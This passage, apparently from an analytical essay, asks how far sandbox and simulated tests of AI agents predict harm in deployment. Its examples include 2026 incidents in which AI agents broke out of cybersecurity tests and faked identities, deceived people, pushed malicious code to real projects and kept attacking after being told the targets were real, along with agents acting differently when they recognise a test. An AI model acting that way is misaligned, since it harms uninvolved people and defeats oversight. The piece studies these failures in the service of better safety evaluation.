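The falls in accuracy also don't predict what would happen in deployment. Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail every time, whereas real tools fail only occasionally. If a fault that lowers accuracy by 30 points occurs in 1 job out of 100, it adds about 3 failures per 1,000 jobs. That hardly affects how useful the agent is, but the company with the booking website claims fewer than one wrongful deletion per 1,000 jobs. If a third of the extra failures deleted data, they would use up that whole allowance. The benchmark doesn't show how many would, because it scores whether the agent made the correct call, not whether a wrong call did harm.

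The AI systems in the study are also weaker than those that companies deploy in late 2026. Most have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the only closed one is OpenAI's o4-mini. Size did not help much within that range. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of LoopTool lost 29.6 points to transition errors, and the 32-billion version lost 39.6.

One remedy from robotics is *domain randomization*, varying the simulator so widely during training that the real world is likely to fall within the range. Zhou and colleagues trained a small agent on tasks with altered observations, actions and rewards. It lost 23.1 points to transition errors, compared with 31.5 for an agent trained on clean tasks, even though its training had included no transition errors. So varied training gives some protection against errors that nobody thought of.

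The improvement is less reassuring for safety than for accuracy, because on a live database an agent that gives up is often safer than one that tries something else. The agent trained on clean tasks failed 808 times after a tool error. In 47% of those failures it gave up and wrote a message instead, and in the other 428 it made a wrong call. The agent trained on varied tasks failed 702 times, but 65.8% of its failures, or about 462, were wrong calls. It had become more persistent, so it made more wrong calls even though it failed less often.

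### What the four parts leave out

A Markov decision process has a fixed set of states, so it can't represent harm to anything outside them. The definition Liu and colleagues use doesn't specify how often the agent starts in each state, and its transition and reward functions don't change over time. Each of these simplifications can be false in deployment, which gives three more classes of error: an environment that isn't isolated from the rest of the world, a different mix of tasks and users, and change over time.

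Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), who approach the problem from testing, give a partly similar list in *AI Sandboxes*. They name six assumptions needed to support a claim about deployment with sandbox evidence: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. Containment corresponds to the boundary, and coverage to the mix of tasks. They combine the evidence by a weakest-link rule, so strong evidence of fidelity cannot make up for weak evidence of containment. This seems right for agents, since even a perfect copy of the booking website gives no protection if it has a working connection to the live one.

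### A boundary that is not sealed

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which its agents gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, an agent has to retrieve hidden data from a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic told the agents in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left internet access open, and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where the agents could look for the data.

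In one scenario, the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The partner, a security company called Irregular, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers normally check whether an invented name belongs to anyone, but they missed this domain, which was little known. In most runs the agents stayed inside the simulated network, but in a handful they targeted the real organisation instead.

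Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought an agent could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic had given the search to an AI agent for speed, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) reports that staff found the missing runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had its AI system Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

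Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the agent. In that account, the agents had acted on a false description of their surroundings that they had arguably been reasonable to believe. By September Anthropic thought the agents had tended to explain away considerable evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the agents believed from what they wrote. But it still held that the incidents would not have happened if the partner's environment had been sealed as intended.

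The two explanations point to separate premises. The first is that the sandbox has no connection to the outside, and the second is that an agent that comes across the real world will recognise it and stop. The second matters only if the first fails, but a safety case that relies on both has to support both, and here they failed together.

AISI's own incident was different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven AI systems and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, spread across 10 runs. It has found no evidence that these actions caused harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

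AISI's sandbox did what it was built to do, in that no agent tried to break into the institute's own systems. AISI's error was to treat the internet only as a place to fetch tools from, when an agent can also write to it and reach people through it. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going out of scope. Misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed.

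Only the first assumption below appeared explicitly in a prompt. The others are implicit in how the organisations ran their tests and reviews.

| Case | Assumption that failed | A check that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | The agent has no internet access | Try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before every run |
| One scenario in those tests | The target organisation does not exist | Look up every invented name before every run |
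| Anthropic's July review | The review covers every run that had internet access | Search all transcripts for outside addresses, whatever their expected settings |
| AISI's test | Agents will use the internet only to fetch tools | Allow only approved sites, and see what the agent tries to reach |
| Some of AISI's tasks | The agent has what it needs to succeed within scope | Have someone solve the task first, using only the agent's prompt |

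The first check takes little effort and works much better than looking for the consequences of an open connection. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 10% chance of finding one. The connection itself could have been found in any run with the fault, whether or not an agent used it.

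Monitoring the agent's reasoning would have been less reliable than a check on the network, which does not depend on what the agent writes. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read an agent's written reasoning after the run, the monitors missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

In August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to verify the configuration before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor the agent while it works. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). This change is sensible because an instruction still applies if the description is false.

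A connection test would have told AISI only what everyone already knew. AISI needed to ask what an agent could do with the connection, and it is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on network access. AISI (2026) has since stated that test environments must prevent harm whether or not agents behave as expected. That conclusion does not depend on the agents' motives, which *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explores through simulated replays. Even a boundary that passes every check can fail if an agent finds an unknown flaw in it. This happened before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines that hack.

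### A different mix of tasks and users

The environment model can be accurate about every single job and still give the wrong overall failure rate, because deployment contains the jobs in different proportions. If a share $w_i$ of the jobs is of type $i$, and the agent fails on a fraction $r_i$ of that type, the overall failure rate is

$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

GPT-5's error rate is 13.5% on English requests and 28.5% on Chinese ones. A test entirely in English gives 13.5%, but if 40% of the real requests are in Chinese and the rest in English, the rate is $0.6 \times 13.5\% + 0.4 \times 28.5\% = 19.5\%$. Liu and colleagues classify the language problem as an observation error, which is right for a single request. For a company estimating its total failures per year, it is also an error about who the users are. The company can correct that error by counting how many customers use each language,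 but fixing the observation error takes a better agent or a program that accepts Chinese.

Reweighting works only for types of job that the evaluators have tested, and Anthropic's incidents included a type that its evaluators had not. Anthropic acknowledges that before the incidents it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added a test of this kind, but it expects other gaps to remain and describes designing tests that represent deployment as an open research problem.

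Some arithmetic shows how much an untested type of job can matter. Suppose that a share $u$ of real jobs resembles nothing in the test, and that the tests limit the failure rate on all other jobs to $r$. In the worst case the agent fails on every unfamiliar job, so the only safe limit on the overall rate is

$$(1-u)\,r + u$$

The 3,000 clean jobs on the copy of the booking website gave a limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose 2% of the live jobs are of a type the test lacked, such as a yearly instruction to remove customers who have not booked for five years. The limit then rises to about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the untested 2%. The true rate is probably much lower, but the test provides no evidence of that. Before the agent starts work, the company could look through a few weeks of past maintenance requests, count those that match no test, and write tests for them.

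### Change over time

An environment model that was right on the day of the test can become wrong later. Irregular points out that people constantly register new domains, so a fictional name that belonged to nobody when an engineer chose it may belong to a real company by the next run. It now recommends checking names continuously. Tools change as well. One alteration in *AgentRobustBench* simulates a change to a program's command format, so a call that used to work now returns a message that a parameter is no longer valid.

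An environment model can become wrong when the agent changes, even if the environment stays the same. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of AI systems, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as their abilities grew. The assumption that agents would only download tools may well have been true of agents that could do little else. A safety case should therefore specify which version of the agent each assumption covers, and for how long. DeepMind did something similar when it limited its expectations for the Gemini case to successors within four months.

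Agents under test can also change the environment for later agents. During AISI's evaluation, one agent left material on a public website, and later agents found and used it. This is a statistical problem as well as a security problem, because the rule of three assumes independent trials. Resetting the sandbox between runs would not have removed the material, which was outside it.

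## What if the agent behaves differently because it recognises a test?

The errors described so far are in the environment and can be found by comparing the copy with the original. A copy can also mislead because the agent notices that it is a copy and acts differently. No maintenance job depends on the logo on the booking website, but last year's logo on the copy can still change the test result if the agent takes it as a sign that the customers are invented. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from the website alone which differences matter, because that depends on what the agent infers from them.

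Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition, right or wrong, that it is in a test. A little algebra shows how it distorts a measured failure rate. Suppose the agent suspects a test in a share $a_T$ of test runs and a share $a_D$ of real jobs. It does harm at rate $h_1$ when it suspects a test and at rate $h_0$ when it does not. If nothing else differs between the test and the job, then

$$\text{measured rate} - \text{real rate} = (a_T - a_D)(h_1 - h_0)$$

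Agents normally suspect a test more often when they are in one than when they are deployed. If suspicion makes an agent more careful, the test understates the risk in deployment, and if suspicion makes it careless, the test overstates that risk.

Suppose the coding agent suspects a test in 99% of its jobs on the copy and 5% of its jobs on the live site. It wrongly deletes data once in 10,000 jobs when it suspects a test and once in 100 when it does not. Its failure rate on the copy is then about 1 in 5,000, so it has a 55% chance of completing 3,000 jobs there without a wrongful deletion. On the live site it fails about once in 105 jobs. Running more jobs on the copy would only give a more precise estimate of the copy's failure rate. The company could correct for a mix of languages by counting its Chinese-speaking customers, but it has no count of how often the agent suspects a test, and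 the agent may never write its suspicions down.

### Three ways to measure it

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with traditional tests, such as maths questions, coding tasks and tests for scheming and cheating. They also used simulated deployment, a method meant to forecast how often a new AI system will misbehave after release. For each simulation, they took a real conversation, removed identifying details, cut it off after a user message and had GPT-5.2 write the next reply.

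For the first measure, *evaluation detection*, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads a finished run and labels it as a test or real use. For the second, *verbalized alignment-evaluation awareness*, a monitor searches the agent's written reasoning for explicit statements that it is in a test. The third, *metagaming*, covers any written reasoning about the oversight process.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
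|---|---|---|
| Evaluation detection | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Verbalized awareness | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none detected in capability tests | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of the real conversations.

The detection figures show that the tests are recognisable, but not that the agent recognised them. Williams and colleagues asked the detector directly, while an agent busy with a task may never consider the question. Written reasoning can understate recognition, because an agent can suspect a test without writing so. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and found that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test, without mentioning it, in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts. The quantity $a_T$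 therefore probably lies somewhere between the written rate and the detection rate. For GPT-5.2 in alignment tests, the written rate is at most 27% and the detection rate is at least 98.9%, which is too wide a range to use for correcting a failure rate.

Some clues are easy to remove. The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users who were trying out the system or wanted help with schoolwork. Other clues come from the purpose of the test. Evaluators who want to know what an agent does when it can reach a live password usually have to plant one, and a conveniently placed password looks suspicious.

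The result for simulated deployments is encouraging, but it comes from favourable conditions. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new AI system would have to continue an older one's. A chat also has little environment to simulate. A coding agent's tools return results that depend on files and servers, and Williams and colleagues had another AI system simulate those results for work by OpenAI's own staff. An AI judge then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge was wrong only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Realistic simulation therefore seems possible even for agents with tools, at least for a developer that has these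 records and this access.

### When the agent thinks nothing is real

Suspicion can also make an agent behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness, by which they mean a suspicion that the test is about the agent's conduct, from *simulation awareness*, the belief that its surroundings are simulated. Evaluation awareness may make an agent hold back, while simulation awareness may lead it to do things it would otherwise avoid. An agent can have one without the other. In a hacking exercise, for example, it knows that its skill is being tested and may assume that its targets are fake, without suspecting that anyone is interested in its restraint.

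Anthropic built a simulation of the incidents in which its agents had broken into real systems, and found that agents often acted recklessly in it. The agent gets a hacking challenge that it can solve only by going outside the permitted scope, while an AI auditor simulates the internet and the people on it. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

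In every harmful run, the agent expressed some belief that the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people or accounts it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they had said the environment was simulated.

Anthropic points out that this belief was correct in the replication, which confounds the result. An agent that attacks an invented company because it can tell the company is invented might leave a real one alone. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and some of its messages may have looked AI-written, which would make the agent's conclusion more reasonable. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do harm on the real internet.

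Mythos 5 had wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet. Anthropic showed the tool results from that incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the agent committed to uploading malicious software to a public repository. When given extra evidence that the internet was real, the agent wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, the same as before. When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the agent never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

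These results suggest that the agent's statements about its surroundings were partly an excuse for finishing the task. If so, the algebra above is too simple, because it treats suspicion only as a cause of the agent's behaviour, when an intention to go ahead with the task may also produce the suspicion.

AISI's replays of its own incident support the same conclusion. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to a real, uninvolved person. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the summary of its work that the agent had before submitting the code, and added up to 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer and the internet were real. They let the agent continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, or asked it about the situation. When asked, after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and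 was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven AI systems in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the six showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Still, an agent's answers about what it would consider harmful are weak evidence of how it will act halfway through a long task.

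Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its agents may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its agents, even though the work was real. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the agent wrote that it was in a simulation.

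The advice seems right, and even rare mistakes of this kind justify it. Suppose the coding agent mistakes the live booking site for a copy in 1 in 100 jobs, and wrongly deletes data in a fifth of those jobs. That alone causes 2 wrongful deletions per 1,000 jobs, twice what the company's safety case allows. The company could discount the agent's recklessness on the copy only if it had separate evidence that the agent can reliably tell the two sites apart.

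### Did newer agents improve, or notice the test?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight AI systems through 100 simulated hacking scenarios. They counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| AI system | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
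| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Anthropic systems released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also recognised the test more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. Both figures were much higher for the newer systems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment.

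Anthropic's September assessment is more optimistic about training. The company's newer agents concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and even when they did, the harm they caused was less severe. They also scored better on a separate test of biased reasoning that Anthropic had not tracked during training. On that test's scale of 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

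Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 that share the first part of their training. The average score was about 5.2 when they split. It ended at about 4.1 for the released version and about 2.8 for a version that had more training on respecting boundaries. Anthropic now considers leaving that training out of the released version a mistake.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates how much AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the better behaviour. AISI does not deny that training helped, and Anthropic offers its explanation as a hypothesis. Both could be right, since the same training might make an agent more restrained and better at spotting tests.

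The comparison of the two versions of Mythos 5 does not rule this out. In some of the extra training tasks, Anthropic made success impossible and rewarded the agent only for accepting failure. Anthropic's simulated hacking challenge also cannot be completed within the rules. An agent with this training may have learned to respect limits, or it may have learned that an impossible task is probably a test of restraint. The difference does not matter in practice if the agent stops at every impossible task, including real ones, but it does matter if real tasks lack the signs the agent has learned to look for.

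How much improvement there is to explain depends on the test. In Anthropic's hacking replication, the rates for Opus 5 (31%) and Mythos 5.1 (33%) were no better than for the older Opus 4.6 (21%), so the apparent progress comes mostly from comparing them with Mythos 5. But in scenarios that tempted agents to break out of a sandbox, Opus 4.6 tried in 56% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

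AISI's replays also give less reason for optimism than its new scenarios. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely delivered malicious code in the scenarios, but both often continued the attack when they took over from Mythos 5 partway through replays of the real incident. They may just be bad at abandoning a plan already under way, but real agents also inherit plans from earlier sessions and from each other. A model can also score zero for reasons unrelated to restraint. When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack in the scenarios, it mainly cited practical obstacles.

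### The Lucas critique and its limits

Economists met a related problem in the 1970s. Governments used statistical relationships from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, to forecast the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these relationships depend on people's decisions, which depend on the policies they expect. In simplified form, the next state of the economy is

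$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is its present state, $x_t$ the government's current action and $\varepsilon_t$ chance. Forecasters estimated the parameters $\theta$ from past data and treated them as fixed. Lucas's point was that $\theta$ changes with $\lambda$, the rule the government follows. If workers come to expect higher inflation, for example, they ask for higher wages, and the old trade-off with unemployment no longer holds.

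Jon Danielsson made a similar argument about banks in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002). A bank's risk model uses past prices to estimate how much the bank could lose. But banks act on their risk models, and their trades affect prices. When prices fall, many banks see their estimated risk rise and sell at the same time, which pushes prices down further. Danielsson concluded that a risk model breaks down once regulators rely on it.

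For an agent, the harm rate takes the place of $\theta$ and the environment takes the place of $\lambda$. More runs on a copy that the agent can recognise do not help an evaluator, just as more data from the old policy did not help Lucas's forecasters. Lucas's remedy was to study the decisions behind the statistics, which for agents means finding out which clues change their behaviour and by how much. Danielsson's warning applies when a test becomes a condition of release. If developers then adjust training until agents pass, a good score will become weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic has made its replications a standard part of testing before release.

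The parallel fails in other ways. Lucas's workers respond to a real change in their circumstances, whereas an agent may respond to a mistaken guess about whether it is being tested. Danielsson's problem arises only when many banks' sales move the market, but a single agent can behave differently on the live site without first changing the site.

Evaluators can also change one sentence in an agent's transcript and rerun it hundreds of times, an advantage over economists, who cannot rerun the 1970s with a different central bank announcement. But each replay is itself an environment model, and agents can recognise it too. In 89% of its runs in AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised simulations too often.

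## How much can a small mismatch change the estimated risk?

A safety case that relies on a copy of the real setting needs an allowance for the mismatch between the two. A small error at each step adds up over a long job, as it does in the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues, so the size of the allowance depends heavily on how long the agent works.

### Measuring the mismatch in one step

Suppose the coding agent sends a command to the booking website's database, and the live site fails a little more often than the copy.

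| Response | Copy | Live site |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 99% | 97% |
| Time-out | 1% | 2% |
| Incomplete answer | 0% | 1% |

The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event $A$. It also equals half the sum of the differences for the individual outcomes $x$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

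In the table, the event with the largest difference is "the command does not succeed", which has a probability of 3% on the live site and 1% on the copy, so the distance is 0.02. The distance ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the two sites have no possible responses in common.

Mathematicians often work with this distance through a *coupling*, a joint experiment that produces both responses from one random draw. For example, a bag could hold 100 tickets, each listing one response for the copy and one for the live site. On 97 tickets both responses are "success", and on one ticket both are "time-out". The last two tickets list "success" for the copy, but one lists "time-out" for the live site and the other lists "incomplete answer". The responses for each side match the proportions in the table, and the two sides disagree on 2 tickets in 100. No set of tickets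 with these proportions has fewer disagreements. The total variation distance always equals the smallest chance of disagreement that any coupling can achieve.

### From one step to many

Suppose the agent works for $H$ steps and that at every step, whatever came before, the distance between the copy's next response and the live site's is at most $\varepsilon$. The "response" must include effects the agent doesn't see, such as a deletion in another system. We run the same agent on both sites, draw one ticket per step, and use the same random choices for the agent on both.

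1. As long as all the responses so far have matched, the agent has seen the same things on both sites, so it takes the same action next.
2. The next pair of responses then matches with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
3. All $H$ pairs match with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$.
4. If they all match, the two runs are identical, and the agent does harm in both or in neither.

The harm rates on the two sites can differ only because of runs that contain a mismatch, so

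$$|p_{\text{live}} - p_{\text{copy}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \;\le\; H\varepsilon$$

At the table's distance of 0.02, this limit is 18% after 10 steps and 98% after 200. A copy that responds wrongly to only two in a hundred commands therefore supports almost no conclusion about a long job, unless we know more about what the wrong responses lead to.

Without such knowledge, nobody can improve on the first of the two limits. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves this for a closely related limit, with a two-state example that carries over easily. Suppose every command is harmless on the copy, while on the live site each command has a chance $\varepsilon$ of permanently destroying data through an undocumented connection. The two sites differ by exactly $\varepsilon$ at each step. The harm rate is zero on the copy and $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$ on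 the live site.

### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, call results of this kind simulation lemmas. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores, and they needed to know how accurate that model must be before the algorithm can plan with it.

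Their answer concerns an environment with $N$ states, a run of $T$ steps and a largest possible return (the agent's accumulated reward) of $G$. If every transition probability and every average reward in the model is within $\alpha$ of the truth, a policy's expected return in the model is within $\delta$ of its real return, provided that $\alpha$ is of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\delta}{NTG}\right)^2$$

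This was encouraging for research on learning algorithms, because the accuracy required grows polynomially with the run's length rather than exponentially. But it also grows with the number of states, $N$, which is astronomical for a database. $N$ appears because Kearns and Singh bound the error in each transition probability separately, and many tiny errors can add up to a large one. Later versions of the lemma remove $N$ by bounding the total variation distance over all the transitions out of a state together.

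Lobel and Parr corrected a different weakness. Earlier proofs added the same error at every step, so after enough steps their limit on the misplaced probability exceeded 100%. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001 and $H$ at 20,000 steps, for example, the limit $H\varepsilon$ is 2. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two sets of probabilities still overlap. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap remains after each step, as in the coupling argument, which limits the misplaced probability to 0.86 in the same example.

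Most of this work is about rewards that an agent can collect at every step. One early mismatch can then eliminate all later rewards, so the possible error in the total grows roughly with the square of $H$. For a harm that counts once per run, the error grows at most in proportion to $H$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that progress must come from training simulators differently, because no tighter analysis is available.

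### Thirty thousand clean runs

Suppose the company tests its coding agent on the copy 30,000 times and sees no wrongful deletion. By the rule of three, the harm rate on the copy is below about 0.0001, at the usual 95% confidence. Suppose also that a job takes 200 steps, which is realistic, since Williams and colleagues note that an agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Finally, suppose the copy is excellent, with $\varepsilon$ no higher than 0.0001 at any step. The limit on the live site's harm rate is

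$$\underbrace{0.0001}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{1 - 0.9999^{200}}_{\text{environment}} \approx 0.0001 + 0.0198 = 0.0199$$

The environment term is about 200 times the sampling term. Ten times as many runs would lower the total from 1.99% to 1.98%, and no number of runs could bring it below 1.98%. With this bound and 30,000 runs, the company could support its claim of fewer than one wrongful deletion in 1,000 jobs only if $\varepsilon$ were at most 0.0000045, or a mismatch in about one step in 220,000.

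Splitting the work into shorter jobs would not help much. If the company divides each 200-step job into twenty 10-step jobs, the limit for each falls to about 0.1%, but the agent does twenty times as many jobs, so the limit for the work as a whole stays the same.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The 2% is a worst-case limit. It assumes that the mismatch is at its maximum at every step, that every mismatch leads to harm, and that the copy would have shown none of that harm.

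An environment model is usually accurate in most places and badly wrong in a few. The agent may work on the copy for weeks without touching the file that contains a live password on the real site. At the step where it opens that file, the two sites' responses differ completely, so the largest mismatch is 1 and the bound above is useless. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the largest mismatch with an average over the situations the agent reaches in the model. If the agent opens the file in one step out of 10,000 and the sites are otherwise identical, the average mismatch is 0.0001. Over 200 steps the limit is again about 2%, as expected, because at most 2% of jobs reach the file.

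Total variation distance also treats every difference alike. If the copy shows last year's logo on every page and the live site shows the new one, the distance is 1 at the first page, and the bound allows any harm rate. Evaluators can ignore the logo when they calculate the distance only if the agent doesn't take it as a sign of a test.

Many mismatches do no harm because the agent recovers. If a command times out, a competent agent checks what happened and tries again. Under the coupling argument, a run counts as lost from the first disagreement, even if the agent later recovers. Suppose the company had good evidence that at most 1 in 50 mismatched runs ends in a wrongful deletion. The environment term would then fall from 2% to 0.04%, and the claim of 1 in 1,000 would hold with a margin. Such evidence would help the company far more than another 300,000 runs on the copy.

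The worst case is more realistic when the harm is too fast for any recovery, as at PocketOS, or when someone has selected the agent for its results in the model. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, warn that optimization amplifies model error in finance. A bank that chooses the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk will tend to choose one whose risk its model underestimates. A company that compares several agents on the copy and deploys the one with the fewest deletions has the same problem. By an argument that Lobel and Parr make about learned policies, the chosen agent's harm rate could exceed that of the truly safest candidate by twice the environment term, or about 4 percentage points in the example.

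### What a detector can show

Calculating with $\varepsilon$ is much easier than measuring it. A detector that tries to tell tests from real use gives a partial answer, because "the detector labels this run a test" is an event like any other. The total variation distance is the largest difference over all events, so it must be at least as large as the difference for this one. For GPT-5.2, the detector flagged at least 98.9% of traditional test runs and 5.4% of real conversations, so

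$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 0.989 - 0.054 = 0.935$$

This distance is between whole runs, so it replaces $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$. Even with a perfect record on these tests, the upper bound on the real harm rate would then be at least 93%, which is too high to be useful.

Part of the gap comes from differences between the tasks, not from errors in the environment. A detector could tell a competition problem from a request for a recipe even if the software around the agent were identical. To isolate the environment's effect, evaluators would have to give the detector runs of the same tasks in both settings.

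We learn much less about the distance when a detector fails. The judge in OpenAI's work on simulated tools did no better than guessing, which gives a lower limit of about zero. The distance could still have any value, because another detector might do better. Human readers did better than guessing in *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026). The paper comes from Nubank, a digital bank that uses simulated customers to screen new versions of its customer-service agent. Seven experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, and recognised 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones. They therefore mistook 16% of the real conversations for simulated ones. Subtracting this from 70% gives a lower limit of 0.54 on the distance, subject to the error of a small sample.

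Word count distinguishes real conversations from simulated ones better than the experts do. Across the four versions that Nubank compared, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations and 22.4% of simulated ones. That difference alone means the distance between real and simulated conversations is at least about 0.67.

Even so, Nubank's simulator gave usable results. The four versions' average failure scores in simulation correlated at 0.74 with those in production, though four points are very few for a correlation. The largest gap between a simulated score and a real one was about 0.12, far less than a distance of 0.67 would allow. Simulated customers talk too much, but this apparently changes the agent's failure rate only moderately. An error of 0.12 is tolerable for choosing between versions that fail in roughly half of cases, but it is far too large for checking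 a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Even the best possible detector can miss a difference that matters. If a detector sees one run at a time, equally likely to come from the live site or from the copy that differs from it in 2% of runs, its accuracy can be at most $(1 + 0.02)/2$, or 51%. Evaluators would need roughly 10,000 such trials to distinguish 51% from guessing, yet every wrongful deletion on the live site could be in the 2% of runs that differ.

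### The worst case at a given distance

Another drawback of total variation distance for rare harms is that it measures absolute differences and ignores ratios. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the AI system uses a browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, an error they attribute mainly to differences between their simulation and the production environment. A total variation distance of about 0.0003 allows that error, even though the observed rate was about 21 times the forecast.

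*Relative entropy* takes ratios into account. If $P$ is the simulator's set of probabilities and $Q$ is the real one, it is

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

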